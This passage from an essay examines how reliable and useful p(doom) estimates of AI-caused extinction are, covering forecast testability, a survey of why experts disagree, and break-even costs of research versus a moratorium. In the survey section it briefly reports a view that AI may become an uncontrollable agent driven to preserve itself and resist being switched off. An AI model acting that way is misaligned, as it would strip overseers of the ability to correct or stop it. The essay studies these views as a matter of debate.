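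Another reply is that someone who refuses to give a number still makes a judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential danger, which implicitly compares the probability of catastrophe with and without restrictions. The criticism is fair, and their claim needs as much support as an explicit forecast. That doesn't mean they should have given an exact figure, because someone can have good reasons to think a policy makes things worse without knowing by how much.

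The strongest reply is that an unreliable estimate doesn't show that the danger is low. In a comment on the essay, a reader accepts that the forecasts are poor but says the uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the danger were negligible. The reader asks whether policies shouldn't also do some good if the danger is high. Without that second condition, a government that claims to trust none of the estimates would still favour the lower ones.

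Forecasters also value changes in an estimate over time. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while commentators were still contradicting each other. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence for crowd forecasts of events whose outcome is known within months. A rising probability of extinction shows that forecasters have become more worried, but nobody can check whether their increased worry was justified.

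Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Survival is weak evidence against most estimates. If one person puts the probability of extinction within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, ten years of survival would shift the odds towards the second person by a factor of only 1.11. A 70% forecast for three years is easier to test, because survival would shift the odds by a factor of 3.3. But Williams's forecast of this kind would no longer apply if governments regulated AI in the meantime.

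Forecasters can partly answer Khlaaf by predicting nearer-term events. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, and $46 billion if it is slow. Accurate forecasts of this kind would show that the experts understand how AI affects crime, but would be only indirect evidence about their estimates of extinction.

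### Do people disagree about evidence, arguments or worldviews?

If the disagreement came mainly from ignorance of the arguments, teaching people the arguments should reduce it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience of AI, from graduate students to published authors. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the danger. The other group saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

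The people who knew more about AI safety were generally more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from rejecting its premises.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Worry can lead people to read about safety, just as reading can make them worried. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who know the terms and chose a career that fits their concerns, and they alone could produce part of the pattern. Familiarity with another safety term, "instrumental convergence", correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic dangers, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that view. The most worried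 participants also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to claim that they worry because they don't understand how AI works.

Field's experiment was a better test of cause and effect. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading, and the warnings had no clear effect. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest change. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, rather than a course or a year of discussion.

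Longer discussion doesn't seem to work much better. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few participants in its tournament changed their minds, even though it offered participants money for persuading others. The follow-up had a similar result. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

"Worldview" is partly a name for the way a person's answers go together. It may reflect different choices of reference class, different levels of trust in institutions or different ideas about what intelligence is. Evidence that nobody has yet, such as a long record of how well companies control agents, could narrow some of these differences. Neither Field nor the institute shows how much of the disagreement comes from each source. Their results do suggest that briefly showing people the arguments would not resolve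 most of it, and that averaging the two groups' estimates would give a figure that neither group believes.

### Using p(doom) to make decisions

A government can still check whether its decision would change across the range of estimates. Suppose it values the loss from a catastrophe at $100 trillion and is considering a $1 billion research programme that would cut the probability by a tenth, and a $5 trillion moratorium on AI development that would halve it. The table shows how high p(doom) must be for each to pay for itself on average. The last column repeats the calculation for someone who thinks extinction would be 100 times worse because it would also prevent future generations.

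| Measure | Break-even if the loss is $100 trillion | Break-even if it is 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Research programme | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Moratorium | 10% | 0.1% |

With the smaller loss, the research programme is worthwhile at both 0.38% and 3%, the probabilities of extinction that superforecasters and AI experts gave in 2022, so the government doesn't have to decide which group is right. The moratorium isn't worthwhile at either probability, but it is at Irving's 50%. With the larger loss, both measures are worthwhile at all three probabilities. People who argue about the moratorium may therefore think they disagree about p(doom) when they really disagree about how to value future generations.

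The calculation also needs a p(doom) that assumes the policy under discussion won't be adopted. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay uses asteroids to explain why. If astronomers were sure to divert any large asteroid, the probability of extinction from an impact would be close to zero, but this would be a terrible reason to stop looking for asteroids. If a forecaster thinks that doom has a probability of 20% without new safeguards and 2% with them, and is 90% sure that governments will introduce them, she will report 3.8%. If a minister then decides that 3.8% is too low to justify the safeguards and cancels them, the forecaster's estimate rises to 20%.

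The reader doubts that anyone can define a "no safeguards" baseline for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell a better product. This is a serious problem for a general p(doom) but a smaller one for a specific proposal, since forecasters can estimate the probability with and without a particular law while assuming that companies otherwise behave as usual.

Bayesians will object that a minister whose estimates run from 1% to 20% still has to decide whether to impose the moratorium, and that doing nothing is also a choice. If the moratorium is worthwhile above 10% and she finds 1% and 20% equally credible, she should act as though the probability were 10.5% and impose it. The width of the range matters only if she can wait, learn more or choose something easier to reverse. On this view, a single p(doom) is a legitimate summary of everything she believes.

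This is a good argument about how one person should make up her mind. But the 10.5% depends on giving 1% and 20% equal weight. If she found 1% three times as credible as 20%, she would get 5.75% and reject the moratorium. No survey or experiment can yet show which weights are correct. A Bayesian can accept that and still act on her number. She would be wrong only if she told the public that scientists had found the probability of doom to be 10.5%.
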